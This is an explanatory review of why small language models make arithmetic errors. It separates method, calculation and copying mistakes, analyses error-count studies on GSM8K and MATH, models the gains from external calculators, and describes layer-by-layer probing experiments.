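# Arithmetic errors in small language models: memorisation, reasoning and the effect of external calculators

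## What is being asked: number facts, procedures and reasoning

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable weights set during training. A small language model has up to about 8 billion parameters, though this limit is a convention. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets the limit at about 20 billion because models below that size can run on a high-end laptop or workstation. Small models often set up a school word problem correctly and then get a calculation wrong. Larger models share this weakness, even though they have helped to resolve open research problems in mathematics. *Close enough?* (2026) points out that they remain unreliable at plain arithmetic when they work without tools.

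Researchers have offered several explanations for arithmetic errors in small language models. The model may never have stored the right number facts, or never have learned a general way of calculating. It may also reason badly about the problem and get the wrong sum as a result. These problems call for different remedies, and a calculator helps with only some of them.

Take a short problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 58 rolls. How many rolls are left? There were 6 × 24 = 144 rolls, so 144 − 58 = 86 are left. A model might go wrong in any of these ways:

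- *6 × 24 = 144, and 144 + 58 = 202.* Both results are right, but the story calls for a subtraction. This is a method error: a wrong choice of quantities or operations, which gives a wrong answer even with perfect calculation.
- *6 × 24 = 134, and 134 − 58 = 76.* The model chose the right expression and got the wrong result for it. This is a calculation error.
- *6 × 24 = 144, and 144 − 85 = 59.* The plan is sound and the arithmetic is correct, but 58 has turned into 85 on the way. This is a copying error.

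A calculator would turn 134 into 144 and rescue that solution. It would leave the other two as they are.

Errors in real solutions can be hard to classify. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined wrong solutions by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Some were miscalculations. For a problem about 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, the model wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 instead of 600. In another problem, a coach works 15 hours a week for 50 weeks at $30 an hour, and the model wrote 15 × 30 for the number of hours. It may have miscopied the 50, or it may equally have picked the hourly rate by mistake, which would be a method error. Wei and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "symbol mapping error".

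Long numbers give clearer examples of miscopying. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) rewrote grade-school problems with numbers between 1 and 10 million. They found copying errors in 4 of 100 sampled solutions by Qwen2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. A typical error turns 1,337,042 into 13,337,042. Shrestha and colleagues count copying and calculation errors together as "non-logical", but there is some reason to separate them. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), training on probability problems generally reduced copying errors but reduced arithmetic errors only a little. This contrast is only suggestive, because a language model did the marking, and it agreed with a human check on 25 of 30 samples for copying and 23 of 30 for arithmetic.

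### Test problems, written working and tokens

Much of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set, which human writers produced for OpenAI. Each problem takes two to eight steps and needs only the four basic operations. In one, Beth bakes 4 batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each. Researchers usually score only the final answer, so the three wrong solutions to the baker's problem would all score zero.

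A model's chain of thought is the steps it writes out before its answer. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write these steps by showing them eight worked examples. In 2022 this helped only very large models; a LaMDA model with 8 billion parameters scored 3.2% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 1.6% with a chain of thought. Today's small models depend heavily on it. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 500 GSM8K problems, and they solved between 45.6% and 67.0% with a chain of thought. When Liu asked each model to answer problems it had already solved, this time with no working, the models got between about 1% and 11% right.

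Liu's experiments also show that copying the final answer from the working is a separate step. Even when the final answer was wrong, it matched the last number in the working in 90% to 96% of cases. When Liu replaced that last number with a wrong one but left the earlier steps correct, the Qwen and Llama models copied the wrong number more than 90% of the time.

The way a number is split up before any arithmetic begins can also cause errors. Models read and write text in units called tokens, and a token may hold one digit or several. GPT-5, a much larger model, receives a long number in groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter last group. So 123456 arrives as 123 and 456, but 12345 arrives as 123 and 45, and the same group "123" stands for thousands in the first number and hundreds in the second. In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5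 was markedly better at adding two equally long numbers when their number of digits was a multiple of three.

### Three meanings of "memorisation"

People who say that a model has "memorised" its arithmetic may mean different things. The strictest meaning is verbatim recall of training text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) test for this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by giving a model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the exact next 48. This kind of recall depends on the wording, so a model that can complete a multiplication table from a worksheet may be unable to use the same product in a word problem.

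A stored number fact is a single result, such as 7 × 8 = 56, that the model can produce whatever the wording around it. Merullo and colleagues compare it to "Paris is the capital of France", a specific piece of information that is not tied to any one sentence. Psychologists have long described human arithmetic in similar terms. *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition* gives the example of a person who knows that 5 + 4 = 9 without calculating.

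Merullo and colleagues use another sense of memorisation, which concerns a model's weights rather than its answers. They removed directions in the weights that matter little for text in general, and found that this damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts while logical reasoning largely survived. They explain that arithmetic relies on weights that serve only a narrow set of inputs. This does not show that the arithmetic is memorised, because weights used only for multiplication could hold either a table of products or a correct rule for multiplying.

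### Procedures, and reasoning as the choice of method

A calculation procedure works on numbers that the model has never seen. The familiar case is column addition: write one number under the other with the digits aligned, add each column from the right, and carry a one whenever a column comes to more than 9. It needs the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and with those it will add numbers of any length. A table of ready-made answers grows much faster. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and about 81 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, so no model can have stored the latter. Reliable success on long, fresh numbers is therefore good evidence of some general rule, though not necessarily the one taught in schools. (Models normally write a sum from the left, while column addition starts at the right.)

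Success on short numbers is much harder to interpret, and GSM8K uses mostly short numbers. Shrestha and colleagues found that 94.9% of the values in its questions and answers are below 1,000. With numbers this small, a model could recall stored facts, follow a procedure, or use heuristics, which are narrow internal rules that make certain answers more likely for certain number patterns without computing the result exactly.

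Column addition also shows that a procedure can depend on number facts, because whoever carries it out has to look up the single-digit sums.

Reasoning, in the sense needed to tell a method error from a calculation error, is the choice of method. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, divide solving a word problem into "abstract formulation", which turns the story into an expression, and "arithmetic computation", which evaluates it. If Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, formulation produces 12 × (50/60) and computation produces 10. Reasoning in this sense belongs to formulation. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, use a broader definition, counting as a reasoning failure any response that departs significantly from expected coherence, relevance or factual correctness. On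 that definition 6 × 24 = 134 is also a reasoning failure, so the question of whether arithmetic errors come from bad reasoning is largely settled by definition.

### One wrong sum, several possible causes

The answer 134 could have come from any of three errors. To multiply 24 by 6 on paper, one takes 6 × 4 = 24, writes the 4 and carries the 2; then 6 × 2 = 12, plus the 2, makes 14, so the result is 144. A model that has learned the false fact 6 × 4 = 14 would write the 4, carry 1 and get 134. A model with correct facts would also get 134 if it always carried 1, which is the right rule for adding two numbers but the wrong one for multiplying. A model with correct facts and a correct procedure could still get 134 if it carried 1 instead of 2 on this one occasion.

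A calculation error may come from a missing or false number fact, a faulty procedure, or a slip in carrying out a sound one, so errors do not divide neatly into failures of memorisation and failures of reasoning. Any of these can happen even when the model has chosen the right method. Identifying the cause requires testing the model on related sums as well as looking at the wrong answer. A false fact should cause errors in every sum that uses it, a faulty procedure should fail on every sum of a certain form, and a slip should occur only intermittently.

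Researchers made these distinctions in people long before language models existed. In *Profiles of mathematical deficits in children with dyslexia*, 8 of 15 children with procedural difficulties subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit was in the top number, which gives 57 for 90 − 47. Brown and Van Lehn called such systematic errors "bugs" and built on a large catalogue of them from pupils' subtraction. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, a summary of their theory, distinguishes bugs from slips, which do not recur in the same regular way. Facts and procedures can also fail separately. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reviews studies of patients with brain damage, some of whom lost number facts but kept their procedures, while others lost procedures but kept the facts. This evidence from people does not establish how a neural network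 does arithmetic.

Slips also produce a recognisable statistical pattern. If a model errs independently with probability q at each awkward carry, it gets a sum with n such carries right with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors in the large models they tested largely fit this pattern.

### A simple model of accuracy

The same arithmetic of chances applies to a whole word problem. Let s be the probability that a model picks the right method, and let p be the probability that it gets any one calculation right. If the solution needs k calculations, the model answers correctly with probability of about

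accuracy ≈ s · pᵏ

A perfect calculator sets p to 1, which raises accuracy to s, a gain of s(1 − pᵏ). Calculator-corrected scoring, in which a program recomputes a model's written equations, is an attempt to measure s this way.

With s = 0.7 and k = 4, a model that gets nine calculations in ten right solves 46% of problems, and a calculator adds 24 points. Raise p to 0.99 and the model solves 67% by itself, so that the calculator adds under 3 points. The number of steps matters as much:

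| p, with s = 0.7 | 2 calculations | 4 calculations | 8 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% (gain 13) | 46% (gain 24) | 30% (gain 40) |
| 0.95 | 63% (gain 7) | 57% (gain 13) | 46% (gain 24) |
| 0.99 | 69% (gain 1) | 67% (gain 3) | 65% (gain 5) |

The formula also shows that two models can get the same score for different reasons. A model with s = 0.7 and p = 0.9 solves 46% of four-step problems, and so does a model with s = 0.5 and p = 0.98. A calculator would add 24 points to the first model's score and about 4 to that of the second, which mostly needs better reasoning.

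All this assumes that errors are independent and that p stays the same from step to step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the same assumption for long tasks, then show that it fails. They gave models of 4 to 32 billion parameters a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as the words came in one at a time, so the models did not have to work out a method. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect at the first step. Yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, went wrong within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would take 69 steps. Accuracy fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. A GSM8K problem takes only two to eight steps, so accuracy has less time to fall.

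Also, s and p are not independent. Shrestha and colleagues found that using larger numbers in otherwise unchanged problems raised the rate of method errors in most of the models they tested. If a model miscalculates mainly on problems where it also gets the method wrong, a calculator will improve accuracy less than the formula predicts.

The formula also leaves out lucky cancellations. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model was asked how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go inside to eat. It worked out that each third was 12 and gave 12 as its answer without subtracting, which was correct by chance.

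Finally, the formula assumes that the model always uses the calculator and that using it has no downside. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, with the ability to run code, and it still got some additions wrong, either because it did not run any code or because it miscopied the result. The formula therefore needs a separate factor for copying. If c is the probability that every number is copied correctly, accuracy with a perfect calculator is s · c.

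## Reading wrong solutions: how many errors are arithmetic

The most direct way to find how often calculation is at fault is to read wrong solutions and label what went wrong in each. Researchers have done this since at least 2022, by hand or with another language model as the judge. The share of calculation errors they report ranges from under a tenth to more than half. Much of that spread comes from the choice of problems and labelling rules rather than from the models.

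### Two counts from 2022

Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems by the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, which solved about 14% of the set. They sorted the solutions by what it would take to correct them. Four (8%) had only arithmetic errors, which a calculator would fix. Another 8 (16%) had a symbol mapping error, and 11 (22%) were missing one step. The remaining 27 (54%) needed substantial rewriting, mostly because they were based on a misreading of the problem.

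Arithmetic was the only error in 4 of the 50 wrong solutions (8%). Another 17 (34%) contained a miscalculation alongside some other error, so 21 (42%) had a miscalculation somewhere. The 8% is an estimate of how many failures a calculator would fix. People who confuse it with the 42% can reach opposite conclusions about how much arithmetic matters.

The second count concerns a model close to the small range. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a family of Google models with extra training on mathematical text and no calculator. The version with about 8 billion parameters solved 16.2% of GSM8K and 14.1% of MATH, a set of 12,000 harder problems from middle and high school. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 52.4% and 27.6%.

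The researchers compared the two models on 216 problems where one model's most common answer was right and the other's was wrong. The smaller model was wrong on 201 of them. Of these errors, 82 (41%) came from incorrect reasoning and 70 (35%) from incorrect calculation. Most of the rest came from misread questions and false facts.

That is a much larger share than LaMDA's 8%, but the sample leaves out every problem that both models got wrong. Those were probably the hardest problems, where a model is most likely to choose a bad method. The 35% therefore applies only to errors that a larger model avoids, and may well overstate calculation's share of all the small model's errors.

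### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, labelled by hand the errors in Llama-3.3-70B's wrong solutions to 583 MATH problems. They used 21 classes of error in five groups. A solution could get more than one label, so there are 634 labels in total.

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Logic, such as applying a theorem where it does not hold | 230 |
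| Understanding the problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 |
| Other | 52 |
| Knowledge of mathematical concepts | 32 |

Arithmetic and algebra errors come to 23% of the 583 problems, but only 61 of the labels in this group, about one for every ten problems, are for plain numerical miscalculation. Another 39 are for faulty algebra, 31 for miscounting the members of a set or range, and 4 for misjudging which of two quantities is larger. An ordinary calculator would be of little use for most of these other errors.

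A wrong final answer does not always come from wrong working. In 37 cases in the group "other", the model reached the correct result but then gave something else as its answer. In 15 more, the model was right after all or the answer key was wrong.

A typical failure of understanding came from a problem about a friend who has at least 200 eggs and has one left over whether they are packed in boxes of 12 or boxes of 13. The model answered 157. Its arithmetic was correct, since 12 × 13 + 1 = 157, which leaves one egg over with either box size. But 157 is below the minimum of 200, and the right answer is 313.

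Yoshida and colleagues chose a 70-billion-parameter model partly because earlier work had found models with about 8 billion parameters weak at arithmetic. They also cite a report that smaller models are more prone to calculation errors. A small model given the same problems would probably make more calculation errors, but it would also make more errors of logic, so its share of calculation errors could be higher or lower.

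Calculation accounts for a larger share of errors in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which benchmarks 53 models, the open ones ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Computational errors made up 47% of all errors by "reasoning models", which are specially trained to write long chains of thought. Standard models made fewer computational errors, and 31% of their errors were correct answers in the wrong format. The paper reports no sample size or labelling method for these shares, which combine models of very different sizes.

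The 14 tasks also differ from word problems. They include adding up a list of numbers, sorting it or finding its median, with values between −1,000 and 1,000. Each question specifies the operation, so the model has almost no method to choose. Perhaps surprisingly, computation still makes up less than half of the errors. The other categories are wrong procedures, incomplete work, wrong formats and unrelated output.

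The highest share of arithmetic errors comes from engineering problems. In *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), three experts labelled 137 wrong answers from four models and traced most of them to calculation errors. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.912 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). The study tested strong models on examination-style problems, and its eleven models scored between 81% and 99%.

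### The evidence on small models

No one seems to have counted how many errors are arithmetic in the wrong solutions of current models below 4 billion parameters. The closest study in subject is *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models on 250 GSM8K problems translated into Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. Two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 2 and 4 billion effective parameters, solved 66% and 79% of the translated problems. The researchers read errors in the Jordanian and Emirati versions and found that mistakes in setting up the problem were the most common, but they do not give counts or separate the errors by model.

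One of their labels, "final step error", also covers both calculation errors and method errors. In one solution with this label, the model adds 175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets 695 instead of 595, which is a calculation error. In another, a pair of boots costs 5 dinars more than two pairs of heels together, which are priced at 33 and 66 dinars. The model answers 99 without adding the 5, which is a method error.

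*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* counts the errors that Qwen2.5, an older family of models, made when working out probabilities in a network of linked variables. OpenAI's o4-mini judged 80 solutions for each of three types of question, including both right and wrong answers. It checked separately for derivation, copying and arithmetic errors, so a solution could have all three. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model made a derivation error in 80% to 93% of its solutions, depending on the type of question, so perfect arithmetic would have fixed few of them. The corresponding range was 40% to 94% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5% to 84% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

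On the easiest type of question, training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's derivation errors from 40% to 16%, while arithmetic errors generally fell only a little. The 3-billion-parameter model's derivation errors also fell, from 80% to 41%, but this is less encouraging because the model was skipping more of the working. The share of its solutions that made no explicit attempt at the central step, summing over the other variables, rose from 36% to 80%. It often just stated an answer, which left the judge no working to mark as wrong.

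### Harder problems lower the share

Difficulty alone can move the share of calculation errors a long way, as the formula from the previous section shows. There s is the chance of choosing the right method, p the chance of getting one calculation right, and k the number of calculations. The model fails on 1 − s·pᵏ of all problems. On s(1 − pᵏ) of them it has the right method and at least one wrong result. The share of failures that are due to calculation alone is therefore

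share = s(1 − pᵏ) / (1 − s·pᵏ)

Take a model that gets 95% of its calculations right, and give it four-step problems of three levels of difficulty:

| Chance of the right method (s) | Wrong answers | Share due to calculation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (easy) | 23% | 78% |
| 0.70 | 43% | 30% |
| 0.50 (hard) | 59% | 16% |

The model calculates equally well in every row. Longer problems instead raise the share of calculation errors, with the middle figure rising from 30% to 44% when there are eight calculations rather than four. The share also rises if the problems stay fixed and the model gets better at choosing methods, even though its arithmetic is no worse.

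The counts are consistent with this. GSM8K was very hard for LaMDA, and few of its failures were due to calculation alone. Almost half of the problems that Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida analysed (282 of 583) came from the hardest of MATH's five levels, and only 14 came from the easiest. Gull and colleagues tested models that solved nearly everything, and calculation slips dominated the remaining errors. They also found that conceptual errors in their set were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones.

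*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. A fine-tuned model often made calculation errors on puzzles with three numbers and on puzzles with four, but it made planning errors much more often with four numbers than with three. The rates for the two kinds of error are not quite comparable, because the calculation rate covers all of the model's working, including abandoned attempts, while the planning rate covers only the final answer.

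### What labelling misses

Suppose a model answers the baker's problem with 6 × 24 = 134 and 134 + 58 = 192. It has miscalculated, and it has also added where it should have subtracted. A labeller who stops at the first error will record only a calculation error. One who looks for the most serious error will probably record a method error, because a calculator would only change the answer to 202, which is still wrong. An early method error can also hide weak arithmetic, since the model may never reach the calculations that the right method requires.

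Some studies make this kind of choice in their definitions. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled samples of 100 wrong answers by a 70-billion-parameter model to problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. Each answer got one label, for its most critical mistake, and "calculation" meant a mistake made despite a correct setup and plan. Under this rule, most of the 17 LaMDA solutions with both a miscalculation and another error would have gone into other categories.

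The error categories also vary. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) has eleven, including "logical", "methodological" and "approach" errors, which two careful readers could easily assign differently. For DeepSeek, one of its three models, logical errors made up none of the errors in calculus, half in geometry and all in discrete mathematics. These proportions suggest that some samples were tiny.

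A calculation error in a failed solution may not be the reason it failed. One solution in the study of probability problems gives 0.22 × 0.51 as 0.1112 instead of 0.1122, but the final answer rounds to 0.52 with either product. Gull and colleagues used a program to recompute the calculations in each solution. It flagged at least one calculation in between 0.6% and 23.2% of the *correct* answers, depending on the model. An expert checked 189 flags and confirmed 171. Counting miscalculations only in wrong answers misses these errors and may overstate how many failures arithmetic caused.

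Language-model judges also make mistakes. In the probability study, o4-mini agreed with one of the researchers about whether the derivation contained an error for 25 of 30 solutions. Yoshida and colleagues labelled errors by hand because earlier studies had found language models unreliable at classifying mathematical errors. The judges' mistakes may not be spread evenly across types of error. Gull and colleagues planted misstated rules in 60 solutions with correct answers, and none of the four language-model judges they tested flagged more than about a third of the misstated rules. A program can check a sum by recomputing it, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a rule was badly chosen. Automatic labelling may therefore catch a larger share of calculation errors than of method errors, and so overstate the proportion of errors that are arithmetic.

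Even a perfect label shows only where a solution went wrong. The 695 in the treasure problem, like the 134 in the baker's problem, could come from a false number fact, a faulty procedure or a slip in carrying, and would get the same label in each case.

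## Testing method and calculation separately

Giving a model each half of the task on its own is a more direct way to tell the two skills apart. Cheng and colleagues did this with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. On GSM8K, the models were much better at writing the right expression than at evaluating it. This is good evidence about models that answer without written working, but it applies poorly to models that write out their steps, which is how people normally use them.

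### One problem in four versions

Each GSM8K test problem appeared in four versions. For the problem about Weng's pay they look like this:

| Version | Question | Correct answer | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 | Both |
| Bare calculation | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | Calculation |
| Numerical formulation | The original question | 12 × (50/60) | Method |
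| Symbolic formulation | Weng earns $x an hour and works for y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) | Method |

GSM8K has no symbolic versions of its problems, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to replace the numbers in each problem with letters and write the matching expression. A program then put the numbers back in and checked that each expression gave the official answer. The researchers corrected the failures by hand.

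GPT-4o mini also marked the symbolic answers. Its marks matched the researchers' in 94% of 120 test cases, but it sometimes accepted wrong answers, such as 12y where the right answer was (12/x) × y. One of the worked examples in its instructions is wrong, because it treats xz(1 − y)/100 and xz − (y/100)xz as equal. When x = z = 1 and y = 50, the first is −0.49 and the second is 0.5. The symbolic scores may therefore be slightly too high, but an error rate of about 6% is too small to account for the main result.

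The choice of letters made little difference. Llama 8B got 45.7% of the symbolic problems right with the usual letters, 42.8% with the same letters in reverse order and 41.0% with random ones.

### Results without written working

In the first round, the researchers told the models to answer without showing any reasoning. Formulation scores were consistently higher than calculation scores on GSM8K. The table gives the symbolic scores of three models and the highest score each could have had on calculation without written steps. This upper limit is 100% minus the points the model later gained by writing out its steps. Llama 8B gained 64.8 points, so it cannot have started above 35.2%.

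| Model | Symbolic formulation | Bare calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | at most 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.5% | at most 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | at most 41.8% |

Final answers alone would greatly understate how often these models work out what a problem is asking. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that, without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5 7B solved 23.1% of GSM8K problems and the 32-billion-parameter version solved 39.9%. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, however, the 7B model wrote a correct general formula for 61.5% of the problems.

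The order changed on SVAMP, a set of easier problems that need a single operation but may include irrelevant numbers. In one, Paco has 26 salty cookies and 17 sweet ones, eats 9 salty and 14 sweet, and the task is to find how many salty ones are left. On SVAMP, even the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did well at bare calculation, often better than at formulation. Small models therefore seem to have the number facts or procedures they need for most short, single sums. Their trouble with GSM8K expressions begins when they have to do several sums at once.

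### Why the calculation test is so severe

A model produces each token with one pass through its layers. If it has to give the value of (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 immediately, it must work out the 9 and double it internally, without writing the 9 down. The formulation tests are easier in this respect because the model writes an expression, such as 12 × (50/60), which is several tokens long. It gets a new pass for each token and can use what it has already written as working.

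Even two operations can be too many for a model to do in one pass. Cheng and colleagues wrote short problems that need two additions or subtractions, such as x + y − z, with numbers no larger than 50. Llama 8B solved only 16.5% of them.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, measured the cost of one more operation. They used GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, and a second set that added one clause and one operation to each problem. Gemma-2-9B, which is slightly above the small range, was one of their models:

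| Model | Working | Standard problems | One more operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Written steps | 85.9% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 24.1% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Written steps | 95.0% | 91.2% |

With the extra operation, both models lost more than two thirds of their correct answers when they showed no working, but far fewer when they wrote out the steps. Their main weakness is chaining sums together without writing anything down, because if they were bad at the individual sums, they would also fail when they wrote them out one by one.

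A bare calculation score also depends on how the question looks. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), three Llama models did the same 2,520 multiplications as plain expressions, as short word problems and as lines of Python code:

| Model | Plain expression | Word problem | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
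| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

The smallest model was more than twice as accurate when a multiplication was set in a story as when it was written as a plain expression. Testing it only on plain expressions would miss products that it can produce. These models had no instruction training, so the exact figures may not apply to the chat versions that Cheng and colleagues tested, but a single format is clearly a poor guide to what a model can calculate.

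### What a chain of thought adds

Cheng and colleagues then repeated all four tests, this time telling the models to think step by step. The table shows how many percentage points each of the four larger models gained.

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Bare calculation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
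| Numerical formulation | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic formulation | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The researchers conclude that a chain of thought mainly helps with calculation, which is right for these tests. But the average gain of 6.7 points on symbolic formulation understates how much it helps small models with the method. The two small models gained 11.0 and 13.2 points, while the two larger ones gained about 1. Formulation scores also started higher than calculation scores, so they had less room to rise. Qwen2.5 7B went from 61.5% to 74.7% on formulation, eliminating about a third of its failures.

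The 17.6-point gain in numerical formulation is harder to interpret because some of it could come from better calculation. A program marked answers correct if they were equivalent to the correct expression. An expression that the model had already partly worked out would presumably pass, and so might the bare number 10.

It is also unclear whether the models answered without working in the first round. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters for final answers only. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and 63% of these long replies contained at least one step of reasoning. Even when the researchers forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were long. To rule out written reasoning, they began the answer for the model and cut it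 off after 16 tokens.

Cheng and colleagues relied on an instruction to stop their models from writing any working in the first round. If the models wrote some anyway, the first-round scores are too high and the measured gains from a chain of thought are too small. This error would matter little for calculation, where the gain is close to 60 points, but more for symbolic formulation, where the gain is small and even a little reasoning in the first round could hide much of it.

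### Following the operation through the layers

These tests show that a model can write an expression when asked for one, but it might use a different method when it has to give only a number. To find out, Cheng and colleagues looked inside Llama 3 8B while it solved one-step problems that they had written in matching pairs. In one pair, a child owns some stuffed animals. A relative sends more in one problem, and the child gives some to a younger sibling in the other.

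Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token in the text. The model's next word depends on the hidden state of the last token. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another to see what information it carries. The main experiment went as follows:

1. The model reads a problem whose solution is 5 + 3 = 8. The researchers save the last token's hidden state at every layer.
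2. The model reads a different problem, whose solution is 11 − 7 = 4.
3. The researchers run the second problem again, but at one layer they replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one. The remaining layers then run as usual.
4. They record how likely the model now is to answer 4, 8 or 18, and repeat the procedure for the other layers.

The answer 18 comes from applying the first problem's operation to the second problem's numbers (11 + 7). It is not the correct answer to either problem, so the model should favour it only if the copied state contains the operation without the numbers.

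When the researchers replaced the state at layer 13, the probability of 18 began to rise, and it peaked at layer 14. From layer 15, the probability of 18 fell while that of 8 kept rising, because the copied state now also included 5 and 3. At layer 18 the model settled on 8. The operation thus appears at around layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrive at 15 and 16, and the model computes the result at around layer 18. Naganna and colleagues later used another method on the same model and similarly found that they could first read off the answer reliably at layer 19, whether the sum came as an expression, a story or code.

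In a second experiment, the researchers took the saved state from a problem with letters, whose solution was x − y, and copied it into a problem whose solution was 5 + 3 = 8. The model's preferred answer changed to 2. The first problem contained no numbers, so the copied state could only have supplied the subtraction. The effect was almost the same when the two stories had nothing in common, and copying the state also transferred multiplication and division. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B went through the same stages at later layers.

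This is strong evidence that the models represent the operation separately from the numbers, and do so before they calculate. It does not show how often each stage fails, and nearly all of it comes from one-step problems with small numbers. The researchers also tested the two Qwen models on problems with two operations, but left out Llama 8B because it solved so few of them.

Qu and Gomes extended the analysis to full GSM8K-type problems and divided the process into four stages, in which the model drops the details of the story, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and computes the result. They found the same order in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama-3.3-70B. However, when Llama-3.3-70B was about to write out its steps, they found no sign of the numbers or the final answer. It fills in the numbers and computes the result as it writes.

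The researchers also switched off 297 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the planning layers of the 70-billion-parameter model. In one problem, fog advances 3 miles every 398 minutes across a city 42 miles wide, so it takes 5,572 minutes to cover the city. With the planning heads off, the model answered 398, without multiplying. With the same number of randomly chosen heads off in other layers, it used the right method but miscalculated, answering 5,570. In samples of 60 failures, wrong or missing operations accounted for 91% after damage to the planning heads and 10% after random damage. Method errors and calculation errors can therefore have separate causes inside a model, at least a large one.

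### When the steps are written out

With written steps, each calculation usually involves only a couple of numbers, which small models handle fairly well, so calculation causes a smaller share of the errors. In *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chung and Toshniwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer GSM8K problems with equations and no other text. For Weng's pay, it would write 12/60 = 0.2 and then 0.2 × 50 = 10. The model's own answers were right 67.85% of the time. When a program recomputed the equations, the score was 67.63%, so correcting the arithmetic didn't help. On problems with changed names and numbers, it raised the score by 2 points.

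Chung and Toshniwal conclude that the main obstacle is choosing the equations, not doing the arithmetic. Their experiment probably exaggerates this, because the same model solved 83.24% of GSM8K with ordinary written reasoning before the training. The equation-only format therefore seems to have caused many of the method errors. The recomputed scores are not entirely reliable either. When the model wrote its equations with descriptive names such as "hourly_rate" in place of numbers, recomputing them lowered the score from 66.41% to 60.50%. Perfect arithmetic should almost never lower a score, which suggests that the program could not evaluate some of the equations properly.

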